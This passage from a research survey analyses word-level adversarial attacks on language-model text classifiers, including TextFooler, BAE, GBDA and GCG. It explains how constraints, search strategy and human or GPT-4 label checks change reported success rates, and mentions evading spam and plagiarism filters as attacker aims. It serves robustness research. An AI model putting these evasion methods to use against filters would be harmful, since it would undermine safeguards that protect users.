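They then used human ratings to set new thresholds. Workers judged whether replacing one word with another generally preserves a sentence's meaning, and the researchers used these judgments to raise TextFooler's minimum cosine similarity between words from 0.5 to 0.9. With that word threshold, they generated texts at five sentence similarity thresholds from 0.95 to 0.99. Workers agreed on average that the texts produced at 0.98 preserved the meaning. The sentence similarity scores come from a BERT-based encoder, so they aren't on the same scale as Universal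 Sentence Encoder scores.

The stricter attack, TFAdjusted, also rejects any swap that adds an error detected by LanguageTool. The table compares it with TextFooler in attacks on BERT classifiers. The workers rated only the three review datasets.

| Dataset | Success, TextFooler | Success, TFAdjusted | Meaning rating, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 85.0% | 13.9% | 3.41, 4.06 |
| Yelp | 93.2% | 5.3% | 3.05, 3.94 |
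| MR | 86.6% | 10.6% | 3.37, 4.18 |
| SNLI | 94.5% | 7.2% | not rated |
| MNLI | 95.1% | 14.8% | not rated |

The raw success rate fell by at least 71 percentage points on every dataset, and the ratings rose to about 4. The altered texts also became harder to spot. Workers' accuracy at telling real MR reviews from altered ones fell from 69.2% to 58.8%, where guessing would give 50%.

Morris and colleagues report that the share of texts with new grammatical errors fell to zero. But they used LanguageTool both to filter the texts and to measure the errors, so this result covers only errors that LanguageTool can detect.

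The paper tests which constraint mattered most by removing one at a time, and the table shows the success rates. The first row gives 14.3% for MNLI, a small inconsistency with the 14.8% given elsewhere in the paper.

| Constraint removed | IMDB | Yelp | MR | SNLI | MNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.9% | 5.3% | 10.6% | 7.2% | 14.3% |
| Grammar checker | 15.0% | 5.8% | 11.6% | 9.0% | 15.4% |
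| Sentence similarity | 45.0% | 22.9% | 28.7% | 31.2% | 44.4% |
| Word similarity | 87.1% | 74.6% | 52.9% | 69.8% | 82.7% |

The word threshold accounts for most of the drop in the attack's success rate. Without it, the attack on IMDB succeeds about as often as the original TextFooler, even though the sentence threshold is still 0.98. Among the review datasets, the success rate without the word threshold rises with text length, from MR to Yelp to IMDB. This may be because changing a single word in a long text barely affects its sentence encoding, although longer texts also give the attack more words to try.

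Finally, they compared two searches under equal constraints on MR. TextFooler's search is greedy, while GeneticAttack uses a genetic algorithm, as GAversary does.

| Constraints | Greedy search | Genetic search |
|---|---|---|
| TextFooler's | 91.1% | 95.0% |
| TFAdjusted's | 10.6% | 12.0% |

Changing the search shifted the success rate by at most four percentage points, while changing the constraints shifted it by more than 80. The genetic search also needed far more queries, about 4,400 per text under the strict constraints compared with 27 for TextFooler's search. TextFooler's paper had reported a higher success rate than GeneticAttack's, and according to this comparison, the difference came from looser constraints. New attacks often change both the search and the constraints, so a higher success rate alone doesn't show that the search has improved.

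### What carries over to gradient search

TextFooler and GeneticAttack are black-box attacks, but the effect of the constraints doesn't depend on how an attack searches. For any text, the constraints and the budget determine which versions are permitted, and an attack can succeed only if the victim misclassifies at least one of them. Gradients can help an attack find such a version faster, but they don't change which versions are permitted.

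The exact percentages don't carry over to gradient-guided attacks. The genetic search has slightly higher success rates than the greedy search, so the greedy search misses some versions that would work, and a good gradient search might find more.

A2T, which uses gradients to rank words, fits the same pattern. Its word similarity threshold is 0.8, between TextFooler's 0.5 and TFAdjusted's 0.9. Singh and colleagues report a 29.1% success rate for A2T against BERT on MR, which is also between the other two attacks' rates. The comparison is rough because each study trained its own victim models and A2T has other constraints.

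GBDA uses soft penalties, which discourage some texts but don't forbid any. Checking the final texts behind its success rates is therefore even more important than it is for attacks with firm thresholds.

### Whether strict filters hide real weaknesses

Morris and colleagues conclude that language models are relatively robust to current synonym attacks when the swaps must preserve meaning and grammar. One objection is that strict filters also remove valid adversarial examples, so a low success rate may reflect the filter's strictness more than the classifier's robustness.

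They published ten randomly chosen attacks on MR reviews, which partly support this. TextFooler succeeded on nine and TFAdjusted on one. One attack that succeeded only with TextFooler changed "always watchable yet hardly memorable" to "always watchable yet just memorable", which makes the review more favourable, so the filter was probably right to reject it. Another changed "a passable date film" to "a presentable date film". This is still faint praise in a review whose writer tells most readers to stay away, so the label probably didn't change and the filter discarded a valid example.

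Such losses are expected because the filter tests for meaning instead of the label. The word threshold also comes from ratings of word pairs without context, so it rejects words that are good replacements only in a particular sentence.

A low success rate can also come from a weak attack. In *destroR*, Ahmed, Shareen and colleagues (2025) tested Bangla sentiment classifiers that they had trained to resist attacks. Their own word-swap attack succeeded only 0.2% of the time, but BAE succeeded 54.2% of the time on the same classifiers, so the 0.2% doesn't show that the classifiers are hard to fool. Their attack, which they call "one-hot", doesn't use gradients but fills gaps with a multilingual language model. They blame the low rate mainly on that model's poor suggestions in Bangla. The 54.2% may be too high, since they did not have people check whether the altered texts kept their original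 labels.

Roth and colleagues found a similar spread when the attacks had the same constraints. On MR, the success rates of token-level attacks ranged from 39.6%, with an average of 42 queries per text, to 93.9%, with 976. The trained paraphrasing model reached 85.5% with 48 queries, compared with 67.7% for TextFooler with 52. Because it could reword whole sentences, it could produce texts that single-word swaps cannot. A classifier that withstands word swaps may therefore still fail on other rewordings that pass the same filter.

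Showing that a classifier is robust within a filter's limits would require testing every version of the text that the filter permits. This is feasible when only a few swaps are allowed. If each word in a 20-word sentence has five permitted replacements, there are 100 versions with one swap and 4,750 with two. With no limit on the number of swaps, there are 6²⁰ versions, or about 3.7 × 10¹⁵. An exhaustive test would still not cover the harmless swaps that the filter excludes.

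The objection doesn't make the original success rates reliable. TextFooler's 86.6% on MR includes many texts that readers didn't accept as having the same meaning, while TFAdjusted's 10.6% omits some valid examples. Without readers' labels for the changed texts, we can't treat either figure as the valid success rate.

### Constraints that depend on the attacker's aim

Whether an attack needs correct grammar depends on what the attacker wants. In an example from Morris and colleagues, someone trying to get a plagiarised paper past a plagiarism checker has to keep it grammatical, because a reader will judge it as a paper. Someone posting abuse on a forum may not care about grammar, as long as the target understands the insult.

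Every attacker has to preserve the label, because if the swaps turn an abusive comment into a polite one, the filter correctly lets it through.

Some attackers need to preserve more than the label. A scam email altered to advertise a different website is useless to the sender even if it is still spam, but a researcher checking a spam filter for mistakes can accept it. Reporting the label test separately from the tests for grammar, naturalness and meaning lets readers apply those that suit their purpose.

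### Adding tokens instead of replacing them

Replacing a word removes any evidence it gave for the true label, while adding a word leaves the original evidence in place. A reader will usually still call a long favourable review favourable if someone adds a few irrelevant words at the start or end. The true label changes only if the added words outweigh or reverse the original text.

BAE can do either. In its insertion mode, it changed "This film offers many delights and surprises" to "This lovely film platform offers many pleasant delights and surprises", which changed BERT's prediction from positive to negative. *Platform* is odd, but the other two additions make the praise stronger, as in the examples from HotFlip.

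The table shows BERT's accuracy before and after each kind of attack. The numbers in brackets are similarity scores from the Universal Sentence Encoder.

| Dataset | Before attack | After replacements | After insertions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon reviews | 96.0% | 36.0% (0.772) | 20.0% (0.922) |
| Yelp | 95.0% | 31.0% (0.856) | 25.0% (0.936) |
| IMDB | 85.0% | 46.0% (0.835) | 31.0% (0.929) |
| MR | 85.3% | 44.1% (0.871) | 32.1% (0.958) |

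Insertions lowered accuracy more than replacements did and kept similarity to the original text higher. The similarity scores are weak evidence that the labels stayed the same, because an encoder that responds mainly to shared words will give a higher score to a text that keeps all the original words.

Garg and Ramakrishnan tested a version of BAE that replaces a word and then inserts another beside it. It had higher similarity scores than replacement alone, but readers identified the original sentiment less often. Their accuracy on three sets of texts was 79.3% to 83.8%, compared with 84.3% to 85.2% for replacement alone. Garg and Ramakrishnan did not run the reader test on insertion alone.

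Inserting a word can still change the label, for example when the word is *not* or the SNLI trigger *nobody*. This is especially likely with inference pairs, because their label depends on the exact meaning of the hypothesis.

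## How many reported successes survive when readers check the label?

The constraints applied during the search don't test whether a text keeps its label, but readers can check this afterwards by labeling the finished texts. Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023) found in their survey, *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, that most papers introducing attacks used very few readers. They counted two participants for TextFooler, three for BAE and none for three other attacks.

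Other researchers who later checked TextFooler's successes accepted between 18% and 93% of them. Much of this gap comes from differences in what they asked readers.

### From a sample of labels to a valid success rate

Readers don't have to label every text. Suppose a victim classifier labels 1,000 texts correctly and an attack changes its answer on 900 of them, a raw success rate of 90%. Readers then label a random sample of 200 of the 900 changed texts and find that 120 have kept their original label. That is 60% of the sample, so

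valid success rate = 0.90 × 0.60 = 54%

The sample could be unrepresentative by chance. The standard error of a 60% share among 200 texts is √(0.6 × 0.4 / 200), or 3.5 percentage points, so the 95% interval extends about 6.8 points on either side. Multiplying both ends by 0.90 gives a valid success rate between about 48% and 60%. With a sample of 50 texts, that range would be 42% to 66%.

Reader studies usually report only the middle figure, the share of successes that kept their label (60% here). That share must be multiplied by the raw success rate before it can be compared with other success rates.

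### Nine attacks on short reviews

Dyrmishi and colleagues ran nine word-level attacks on sentiment classifiers for MR, IMDB and Yelp, all built on DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT. The attacks produced 25,283 successes, from which the study drew its changed texts, using only those of up to 50 words.

The readers were 378 adults, 200 of them from the paid survey site Prolific and the rest from LinkedIn, university networks and similar channels. In the first part of the questionnaire, each person saw five changed texts mixed with five untouched ones and marked every text as positive or negative. Nobody saw both versions of the same text.

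In the study by Dyrmishi and colleagues, readers chose the original label for 71.86% of the changed texts and 88.78% of the untouched ones. The researchers conclude that people would put the other 28.14% of changed texts in a different class. But some of that 28.14% must be ordinary disagreement, because readers also disagreed with the dataset's label on 11.22% of the untouched texts.

A simple correction is possible because there are only two labels. Let *k* be the share of changed texts that kept their label and *e* the rate at which readers err. A reader picks the original label either by correctly reading a text that kept it or by misreading a text that lost it:

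agreement = *k* × (1 − *e*) + (1 − *k*) × *e*

Solving for *k* gives

*k* = (agreement − *e*) / (1 − 2*e*)

If readers err as often on changed texts as on untouched ones, *e* is 0.1122 and *k* is (0.7186 − 0.1122) / 0.7756, or about 78%.

That assumption probably makes *k* too low. On a scale from 1 to 4, readers rated the clarity of the changed texts 2.60 on average and that of the untouched texts 3.44, and people are likely to misread unclear texts more often. If the error rate on changed texts were 20%, the same level of agreement would imply that 86% kept their label.

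The table shows the correction for each attack, using the 11.22% error rate. FGA is a faster version of GeneticAttack, IGA is another genetic search, and PSO searches over words that share basic units of meaning. CLARE, like BAE and BERT-Attack, takes its replacements from a masked language model. The last column comes from a later part of the questionnaire, where readers saw both versions of a text and rated from 1 to 4 how well the attack had preserved the meaning.

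| Attack | Readers chose the original label | Implied share that kept it | Meaning preserved (1–4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| IGA | 87.5% | 98% | 2.58 |
| Kuleshov | 86.8% | 97% | 2.09 |
| TextFooler | 85.9% | 96% | 2.47 |
| FGA | 84.2% | 94% | 2.67 |
| PWWS | 74.8% | 82% | 2.09 |
| BERT-Attack | 71.1% | 77% | 2.07 |
| PSO | 63.5% | 67% | 1.99 |
| BAE | 55.4% | 57% | 1.70 |
| CLARE | 55.4% | 57% | 1.70 |

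Agreement for the top four attacks didn't differ significantly from agreement on untouched texts. The order of these four means little because IGA's figure is based on only 88 judgements. The three attacks that use masked language models are all in the lower half, which fits those models' tendency to suggest antonyms.

The 55.4% agreement figure for BAE and CLARE is hard to interpret because the questionnaire offered no "neither" option, and readers who guess between two labels match the original half the time. The swaps could have reversed the sentiment of 43% of the texts, or left most of the texts with no clear sentiment.

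Readers chose the original label 12 percentage points more often for Kuleshov than for PWWS, even though the two attacks have the same rating for meaning.

The sample contains many heavily edited texts because Dyrmishi and colleagues drew from the whole range up to 40% of words changed, instead of matching what the attacks usually produce. By their counts, about 63% of the judgements were about texts where the attack had replaced more than a fifth of the words. However, they found no correlation between the share of words replaced and the readers' agreement with the original label. Proficiency in English also made little difference, as agreement was between 70.7% and 72.6% for all three groups of speakers.

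The study left out HotFlip because it was incompatible with the newer BERT-based models, so none of the nine attacks uses gradients to choose replacement words. HotFlip's own reader study was about misspellings. Neither study shows how often an unconstrained gradient-guided word swap changes the label.

### People as attackers

If the best automated attacks often spoil the text, people might do better. Mozes, Bartolo and colleagues tested this in *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification* (2021), using 43 crowd workers and a RoBERTa classifier that was 93.8% accurate on IMDB reviews.

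After three practice tasks, each worker tried to make the classifier mislabel four reviews by replacing single words, without adding or deleting any. The researchers told workers to preserve the meaning and grammar. After every round of changes, the screen showed the classifier's new answer and highlighted the words that most affected that answer. Workers had to try at least 15 rounds per review. The researchers then ran four automated attacks on the same 170 reviews.

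A separate group rated the sentiment of every text from 1 to 5, with an average of 3.55 raters per text. A text counted as positive if its mean rating was above 3 and negative if it was below. The last column in the table below is the product of the other two.

| Attacker | Changed the classifier's answer | Successes that kept their sentiment | Estimated valid successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 99.4% | 93% | 92% |
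| PSO | 100% | 82% | 82% |
| BAE | 43.0% | 82% | 35% |
| FGA | 38.2% | 86% | 33% |
| People | 48.8% | 58% | 28% |

The estimates are somewhat optimistic because the analysis dropped 80 texts with a mean rating of exactly 3, which have no clear sentiment.

People did worst at keeping the sentiment, despite their instructions. Edited reviews kept their sentiment in 90% of the workers' failed attempts to fool the classifier, but in only 58% of their successful ones. The rate was also lower among successes for FGA (86%, compared with 98% for failures) and BAE (82%, compared with 97%). These gaps suggest that, as in the earlier filter example, edits that change the sentiment are overrepresented among successes because they are more likely to change the classifier's answer. The live feedback may have strengthened this effect by rewarding workers for those edits.

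The automated attacks kept the label more often here than in the study of short reviews, likely in part because these reviews were longer. One reviewer called a film "one of the dullest movies" ever seen. TextFooler changed *dullest* to *neatest* and PSO changed it to *deepest*, which turns the complaint into praise. Raters who saw the whole review still gave both versions 1.0, the most negative rating possible, because the rest of the text was negative. This study also averaged several raters' scores, which removes some individual mistakes, whereas Dyrmishi and colleagues counted each reader's answer separately.

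Mozes, Kleinberg and Griffin (2022), in *Identifying Human Strategies for Generating Word-Level Adversarial Examples*, examined the edited reviews that had kept their sentiment. People chose words that were more common than those the automated attacks chose. Their replacements were typically about half as common in the classifier's training data as the originals, while TextFooler's were about one-twelfth as common. People also replaced emotionally charged words slightly more often than any of the automated attacks did.

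People needed an average of 10.9 queries for each successful, sentiment-preserving example, compared with 515 for TextFooler and about 141,000 for PSO. The count for people excludes the queries needed to highlight important words.

### What the 90% in *Adversarial GLUE* means

For *Adversarial GLUE*, Wang and colleagues attacked classifiers for five tasks and filtered the results to build a test set. In their abstract, they attribute a failure rate of around 90% to attacks that change the meaning or mislead human annotators too. But their own breakdown shows that most of the rejected texts never reached an annotator, so the 90% figure does not show that only one success in ten is valid.

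The filters for word-level attacks ran in this order:

1. **Transfer.** The attack generated each text against one of three models: BERT, RoBERTa or a group of RoBERTa models. The text had to fool the other two as well.
2. **Amount of editing.** The attack could have changed no more than 15% of the words.
3. **Agreement.** At least four of five annotators had to choose the same label.
4. **Original label.** The majority label had to match the label of the original text.

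The table shows the share of successful attacks that each filter removed, averaged over five word-level attacks. Rows may not add up to 100% because of rounding.

| Task | Failed to transfer | Too many edits | No agreement | Label changed | Kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 61.5% | 16.0% | 8.1% | 3.9% | 10.4% |
| MNLI | 41.4% | 39.4% | 8.6% | 5.0% | 5.6% |
| RTE | 56.0% | 21.4% | 7.1% | 5.9% | 9.5% |
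| QNLI | 63.6% | 18.6% | 9.2% | 3.3% | 5.4% |
| QQP | 50.7% | 34.0% | 5.7% | 4.7% | 5.0% |

The two automatic filters together removed 77% to 85% of the successes according to the paper's table, though its text gives 60% to 80%. Neither filter checks the label, so both can reject valid adversarial examples.

The label filter removed only 3% to 6% of successes, but more may have changed the label, because this filter ran last and could remove only texts that had passed the other three. A fairer calculation uses only the texts that annotators saw. For 29% (MNLI) to 47% (SST-2) of these, at least four annotators agreed on the original label. For another 18% to 31%, a clear majority chose a different label, and for the remaining 32% to 52%, fewer than four annotators agreed.

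Even these shares come from an unusual selection of texts. A swap that changes the true label is likely to change the answers of all three models, so changed labels may be more common among the texts that pass the transfer filter than among all the texts the attacks produced. The limit on editing probably makes them less common. The table can't show which effect is larger.

Some of the disagreement also comes from the annotators. They had to pass a training test, but their individual accuracy on unaltered MNLI texts was only 80.4%. If their mistakes were independent, at least four of five annotators would choose the correct label for only 75% of these texts. For SST-2, where individual accuracy was 89.2%, the figure would be 91%. These are rough estimates, because people tend to make mistakes on the same difficult texts.

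Annotators still agreed much less on the changed texts. Fleiss' kappa measures agreement among several annotators, with 0 at chance level and 1 for perfect agreement. It fell from 0.68 on ordinary QNLI pairs to 0.11 on the changed ones, and from 0.74 to 0.26 on SST-2.

Results varied more by type of edit than the averages show. TextBugger makes small changes to spelling, such as adding a space inside a word, so readers can still recover the original word. Of its SST-2 texts that reached annotators, 78% passed both tests, compared with 37% for TextFooler, which replaces the original words with different ones.

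One of the five, CompAttack, is a white-box attack that optimises changes in the embedding space and combines misspellings with word swaps. By the same calculation, 50% of its texts passed on SST-2 but only 17% on MNLI. A clear majority of readers chose a new label for 41% of its MNLI texts, so access to the victim model's parameters did not prevent label changes.

### Asking about meaning instead of the label

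Zhou and colleagues report the lowest shares of valid examples. Five of the paper's authors and GPT-4, using the same instructions, scored how similar each changed text was in meaning to the original, from 1 (completely different) to 5 (identical). For each judge, the table shows what remained of each attack's success rate after the texts judged invalid were removed.

| Attack | Raw success rate | After human judgement | After GPT-4's judgement |
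|---|---|---|---|
| A2T | 80.1% | 45.2% | 39.7% |
| PWWS | 87.6% | 29.0% | 29.1% |
| FGA | 94.3% | 28.8% | 35.3% |
| TextFooler | 98.8% | 17.8% | 20.0% |
| BAE | 99.6% | 11.7% | 13.3% |

Ranking the attacks by human judgement exactly reverses their order by raw success rate. BAE has the highest raw success rate but ranks last with human readers, and A2T moves from last place to first. A2T uses the gradient only to rank words and has the most constraints of the five attacks, so its result isn't evidence that gradients preserve meaning.

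Humans accepted 56% of A2T's successes and 12% of BAE's, but automatic similarity scores would not have revealed this difference. All five attacks had an average BERTScore between 94.7 and 96.0 out of 100.

GPT-4 was too expensive to run on every candidate text, so Zhou and colleagues trained a small model, AVLLM, to imitate it. They had GPT-4 score and briefly explain 13,797 successful attacks by TextFooler, BERT-Attack and PWWS, then used about 12,000 of these to fine-tune TinyLlama, an open language model with 1.1 billion parameters. AVLLM takes an original and a changed text and produces an explanation and a score. It can also act as a constraint during the search, but here it only checks finished texts.

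The number of successes that survive depends heavily on the lowest score that counts as valid. In the paper's examples, changing "a solid job" to "a solid labor" scores 4, while changing "sharp, smart satire" to "sharp, impertinent irony" and "also" to "too" scores 2. The table shows success rates against BERT at two thresholds.

| Attack | AG News: raw | Score 2 or more | Score 3 or more | MR: raw | Score 2 or more | Score 3 or more |
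|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A2T | 56.2% | 24.6% | 7.5% | 71.8% | 54.0% | 19.6% |
| TextFooler | 93.3% | 23.3% | 5.9% | 93.9% | 50.3% | 16.0% |
| BAE | 96.8% | 15.5% | 1.3% | 96.3% | 27.0% | 4.9% |

Raising the threshold by one point cuts A2T's success rate on AG News by more than two-thirds. Neither threshold has a special connection to the true label, so anyone quoting a rate from this table should also give its threshold.

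TextFooler loses far more of its successes on news than on film reviews. This makes sense because the score measures changes in meaning rather than changes in label. News items are longer than MR extracts, so an attack usually replaces more words, and each replacement can make a fact wrong. But one or two swaps rarely move a news item to another topic, so AVLLM's rates for AG News may greatly understate the number of valid adversarial examples.

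The next table expresses all three sets of judgements as the share of successes that readers accepted. The first column comes from the full-length IMDB reviews, the second from the short reviews without correction for reader error, and the third from the human scores for meaning.

| Attack | Same sentiment, full-length reviews | Same sentiment, up to 50 words | Same meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 93% | 86% | 18% |
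| FGA | 86% | 84% | 31% |
| BAE | 82% | 55% | 12% |
| PSO | 82% | 64% | not tested |
| PWWS | not tested | 75% | 33% |
| A2T | not tested | not tested | 56% |

The columns also differ in the classifiers attacked and the texts used, so the question readers were asked can't explain the whole gap. It probably explains most of the gap for TextFooler, whose two sentiment results are close together and far from its result for meaning. Dyrmishi and colleagues found a similar difference in a single study, where TextFooler's texts usually kept their label but averaged only 2.47 out of 4 for preserving meaning.

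The first two columns are relevant to how often a sentiment classifier makes a real mistake. The third is relevant to an attacker whose text must still make the same claims. BAE does poorly on both questions, with the lowest figure in every column (tied with PSO in the first).

### Language models as judges

Reader studies are slow and expensive, so a language model is an attractive substitute. In the comparison by Zhou and colleagues, the success rates measured with GPT-4 were within 7 percentage points of those measured with human readers for all five attacks.

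Agreement on individual texts was less close. GPT-4 and the human judges gave the same score 72% of the time and were within one point of each other 99% of the time. The 99% figure is weaker evidence of agreement than it seems, because most changed texts had low scores, and a judge that always answered 2 would be within one point of every 1, 2 and 3. A one-point difference can also decide whether a text counts as valid, as the two thresholds show.

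AVLLM matched the human scores exactly 86% of the time, more often than GPT-4 did, even though it learned from GPT-4's scores. The human judges were also the paper's authors, so it would be useful to repeat the comparison with people who didn't help design the scale.

The instructions may also have influenced the scores, because they marked the changed words with brackets and described the changes as edits such as synonym substitutions. A judge who knows where to look may notice a small difference that an ordinary reader would miss. To test whether the changed text keeps its label, a judge should see only that text and the list of possible labels, as the readers of short reviews did.

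More recent evidence on that narrower task is less encouraging. *Truth or Twist?* (2025) found that even the best judge models disagreed considerably with human readers about whether a rewritten text had a new label, although those texts were unusually hard to judge.

A model that judges labels is itself a text classifier and can make the same mistakes as the victim. Suppose an unusual synonym makes the victim misclassify a favourable review as unfavourable. If the judge makes the same mistake, it will treat the true label as changed and reject a valid adversarial example. This is less likely when the judge is much more capable than the victim, as GPT-4 is compared with BERT. When the victim is a leading language model, a better judge may not exist.

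Researchers can measure a model judge's errors by mixing untouched texts with the changed ones and having people label a random sample of both. The correction for human readers then also works for the model judge, as long as researchers estimate its error rate on changed texts from changed texts that people have checked.

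## Why do success rates differ so much between tasks?

HotFlip changed a classifier's answer on 98% of AG News items but only 2% of SST film-review sentences. The news attack targeted a character-level classifier and could change up to a tenth of the characters. The film-review attack targeted a word-level classifier and could replace only one or two words, under strict constraints. The film-review sentences were also shorter and had two possible labels instead of four. Any of these differences could explain part of the gap, so the two figures don't show that news is easier to attack than film reviews.

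### The same attacks on several tasks

In *Adversarial GLUE*, Wang and colleagues ran five word-level attacks on five tasks. The table shows the success rates before filtering, averaged over the study's three victim models.

| Task | CompAttack | BERT-Attack | TextFooler | PSO | TextBugger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 31.9% | 39.8% | 95.4% | 89.1% | 88.1% |
| QQP | 49.3% | 43.7% | 48.6% | 45.9% | 57.9% |
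| QNLI | 67.2% | 60.5% | 67.0% | 71.9% | 82.5% |
| MNLI | 68.6% | 65.0% | 61.5% | 78.5% | 69.4% |
| RTE | 73.4% | 72.1% | 75.7% | 76.7% | 85.9% |

CompAttack, the only white-box attack of the five, has its lowest success rate on SST-2, where TextFooler has its highest. Both attacks started from the same sentences and targeted the same models, so the difference of 63 percentage points must come from the attacks themselves. One guess is that CompAttack is limited on short sentences because it is designed to change as few words as possible. BERT-Attack also has a low success rate on SST-2, and a guess here is that its usual design lowers the rate by removing antonyms from its suggestions, which it does only for sentiment tasks.

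The pattern is much more consistent across attacks for the other four tasks. Among these, all five attacks have their lowest success rate on QQP, and four of the five have their highest on RTE.

The low rates on QQP may come from pairs of questions that differ in meaning, since changing one word will rarely make them match. If 60% of the pairs differ, and an attack succeeds on 10% of those and on 95% of the matching pairs, its overall rate would be 44%, close to the rates in the table.

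The results for T3, another white-box attack in the same study, fit this explanation. T3 alters a sentence through its syntax tree, and it succeeded on 48% of QQP pairs but on more than 91% of the texts in every other task. Separate success rates for matching and differing pairs would test the explanation directly.

GBDA's success rates vary much less between tasks. The table shows its effect on BERT in Guo and colleagues' white-box test, with success rates calculated from the accuracies. DBPedia is a collection of encyclopedia entries sorted by subject. MNLI has two test sets, one with the same genres as the training data (matched) and one with different genres (mismatched). The two figures for each set appear to be for attacks on the hypothesis and on the premise.

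| Task | Labels | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Raw success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | 4 | 95.1% | 2.5% | 97.4% |
| IMDB | 2 | 93.0% | 3.0% | 96.8% |
| Yelp | 2 | 97.3% | 4.7% | 95.2% |
| DBPedia | 14 | 99.2% | 7.1% | 92.8% |
| MNLI, matched | 3 | 84.6% | 7.1%, 10.2% | 91.6%, 87.9% |
| MNLI, mismatched | 3 | 84.5% | 7.4%, 8.8% | 91.2%, 89.6% |

GBDA's only firm requirement is that the victim model misclassifies the final text. With these loose limits, its gradient search can find a version that BERT labels differently for about nine texts in ten on every task, so its success rates vary little between tasks.

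Larger differences appear when an attack's rules exclude altered texts that would fool the classifier. The same rule can exclude most of these texts in one task and few in another, so the order of tasks by success rate can differ between attacks. CompAttack's 31.9% success rate on SST-2 is therefore poor evidence that sentiment classifiers are hard to fool, since TextFooler fooled the same classifiers on 95.4% of the texts. QQP classifiers may actually be hard to fool, because no attack in the study exceeded 58% on that task, but Guo and colleagues didn't try GBDA on it.

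An attack that can change a text's true label can succeed on any task, so GBDA's similar success rates across tasks don't show that every task has the same share of valid adversarial examples.

### How constraints change the order

Morris and colleagues showed the effect of constraints directly by tightening TextFooler's constraints while keeping the same search, tasks and type of victim. Under the original constraints, IMDB had the lowest success rate of the five tasks, at 85.0%, and MNLI the highest, at 95.1%. Under the stricter constraints, MNLI still had the highest rate, at 14.8%, but IMDB rose to second, at 13.9%, and Yelp fell from third to last, at 5.3%.

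The highest rate was 1.1 times the lowest before the change and 2.8 times the lowest after it. Part of that increase comes from using ratios, since the lowest rate before the change was 85% and no rate can be 2.8 times that. The gap between the highest and lowest rates barely changed, from 10.1 to 9.5 percentage points. The odds of success (successes per failure) were 3.4 times as high for the top task as for the bottom task before the change and 3.1 times as high after it. The evidence that constraints affect tasks differently therefore comes more from the change in the tasks' order than from the larger ratio.

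When Morris and colleagues removed the word-similarity threshold from the strict attack, the success rate rose to 14 times its previous value on Yelp, 10 times on SNLI and 5 to 6 times on the other three tasks. Removing the threshold permits more replacements, so this result is good evidence that the number available affects the success rate.

It doesn't show why the success rate fell most on Yelp. The words that influence a Yelp classifier may have few close substitutes, or they may have many that the classifier scores similarly. Counting the permitted replacements for each task would help distinguish these explanations.

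Tasks with similar raw success rates can also differ once the finished texts are checked for changes in meaning, as AG News and MR did in the study by Zhou and colleagues.

### How the victim changes the order

Yang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing Adversarial Robustness of Large Language Models*, tested one gradient-guided word-swap attack on five tasks and 13 language models, the largest with 13 billion parameters. They fine-tuned each model on each task first. The attack repeats these steps:

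1. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to every word's embedding, averaging over the pieces if the tokenizer has split a word, and choose an influential word.
2. List possible replacements with DeepFool, a method from image attacks that estimates the shortest route to a different answer.
3. Remove replacements whose cosine similarity to the original word is below a threshold.
4. Make the swap that moves the text's embedding furthest along the gradient.

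Step 4 is close to HotFlip's estimate, but the printed formula ignores the sign of the movement, so it could lead to a swap that lowers the loss. If the program also ignores the sign, the attack is weaker than it could be.

The table shows raw success rates against the largest model in each of three families. T5 has an encoder that reads the text and a decoder that writes the answer, while OPT and Llama have only a decoder.

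| Task | Labels | T5, 11 billion | OPT, 13 billion | Llama, 13 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MRPC (do two sentences match?) | 2 | 92.0% | 11.6% | 11.9% |
| SST-2 | 2 | 76.7% | 18.5% | 15.7% |
| IMDB | 2 | 66.0% | 15.0% | 13.0% |
| AG News | 4 | 8.1% | 18.1% | 17.7% |
| DBPedia | 14 | 11.1% | 20.2% | 26.6% |

Two of the T5 figures are inconsistent within the paper. The paper lists 15.3% for AG News, but its accuracies before and after the attack give 8.1%. For IMDB, another table in the paper gives 47.5% and assigns the 66.0% to Flan-T5, a version of T5 with extra training on instructions. IMDB's place in the order is the same with either figure.

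MRPC is the easiest of the five tasks to attack on T5 and the hardest on both OPT and Llama. The two topic tasks are the hardest on T5, but one of them, DBPedia, is the easiest on OPT and Llama. Testing only T5 or only Llama would therefore lead to opposite conclusions about whether topic classifiers resist word swaps.

Yang and colleagues conclude that decoder-only models are more robust to this attack. The attack also changed a smaller share of the words when used against those models, averaging about 6% to 9% for the two largest, compared with 9% to 20% for T5. They define this share as the amount of editing needed to change the answer, so it may describe only the texts that were easiest to attack. Comparing success rates at the same number of swaps would be fairer. Their examples also include nonsensical edits, such as changing "messed up" to "eventhough up", so these are raw success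 rates.

The form of the attacked model's output can also affect the success rate. Adding a classification layer to the smallest OPT model, which otherwise predicts the label as its next word, raised the attack's success rate on IMDB from 23.0% to 31.5%. For the 13-billion-parameter model, the same change raised it only from 15.0% to 16.4%.

The finished *Adversarial GLUE* test set shows that which task is harder can depend on the model, even when the texts stay the same. ELECTRA and DeBERTa, two language models from 2020, had almost the same accuracy on its SST-2 texts (58.6% and 57.9%), but on RTE ELECTRA scored 23.0% and DeBERTa scored 79.0%. The RTE set has only 304 texts, but chance can't plausibly explain a gap that large.

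### Model size on spam and film reviews

*Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (Howe, McKenzie and colleagues, 2025) compares two tasks, spam detection and IMDB, in a better-controlled way. It uses greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), a white-box attack that appends ten tokens to the text and keeps the original words. In each round, GCG uses the gradient to shortlist replacements for the added tokens, runs the model on 128 of the possible single-token changes, and keeps the best.

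In both tasks, the attack added ten tokens to each text and ran for ten rounds, so a long review gave it no more positions to change than a short e-mail. Both tasks also have two labels. The attacked models came from Pythia, a family with the same basic design and training data, and ranged from 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters.

On IMDB, the median success rate fell from almost 100% against the smallest model to below 20% against the largest. On spam, the attack succeeded more often against a model with 6.7 billion parameters than against one with 124 million. In a second model family, Qwen2.5, larger models were also somewhat more robust on IMDB but not on spam.

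The difference between the two tasks therefore depends on model size, even with the same attack and budget. Yang and colleagues found a similar interaction with a different attack. As T5 grew from 60 million to 11 billion parameters, the attack's success rate fell from 59.5% to 11.1% on DBPedia but only from 95.9% to 92.0% on MRPC.

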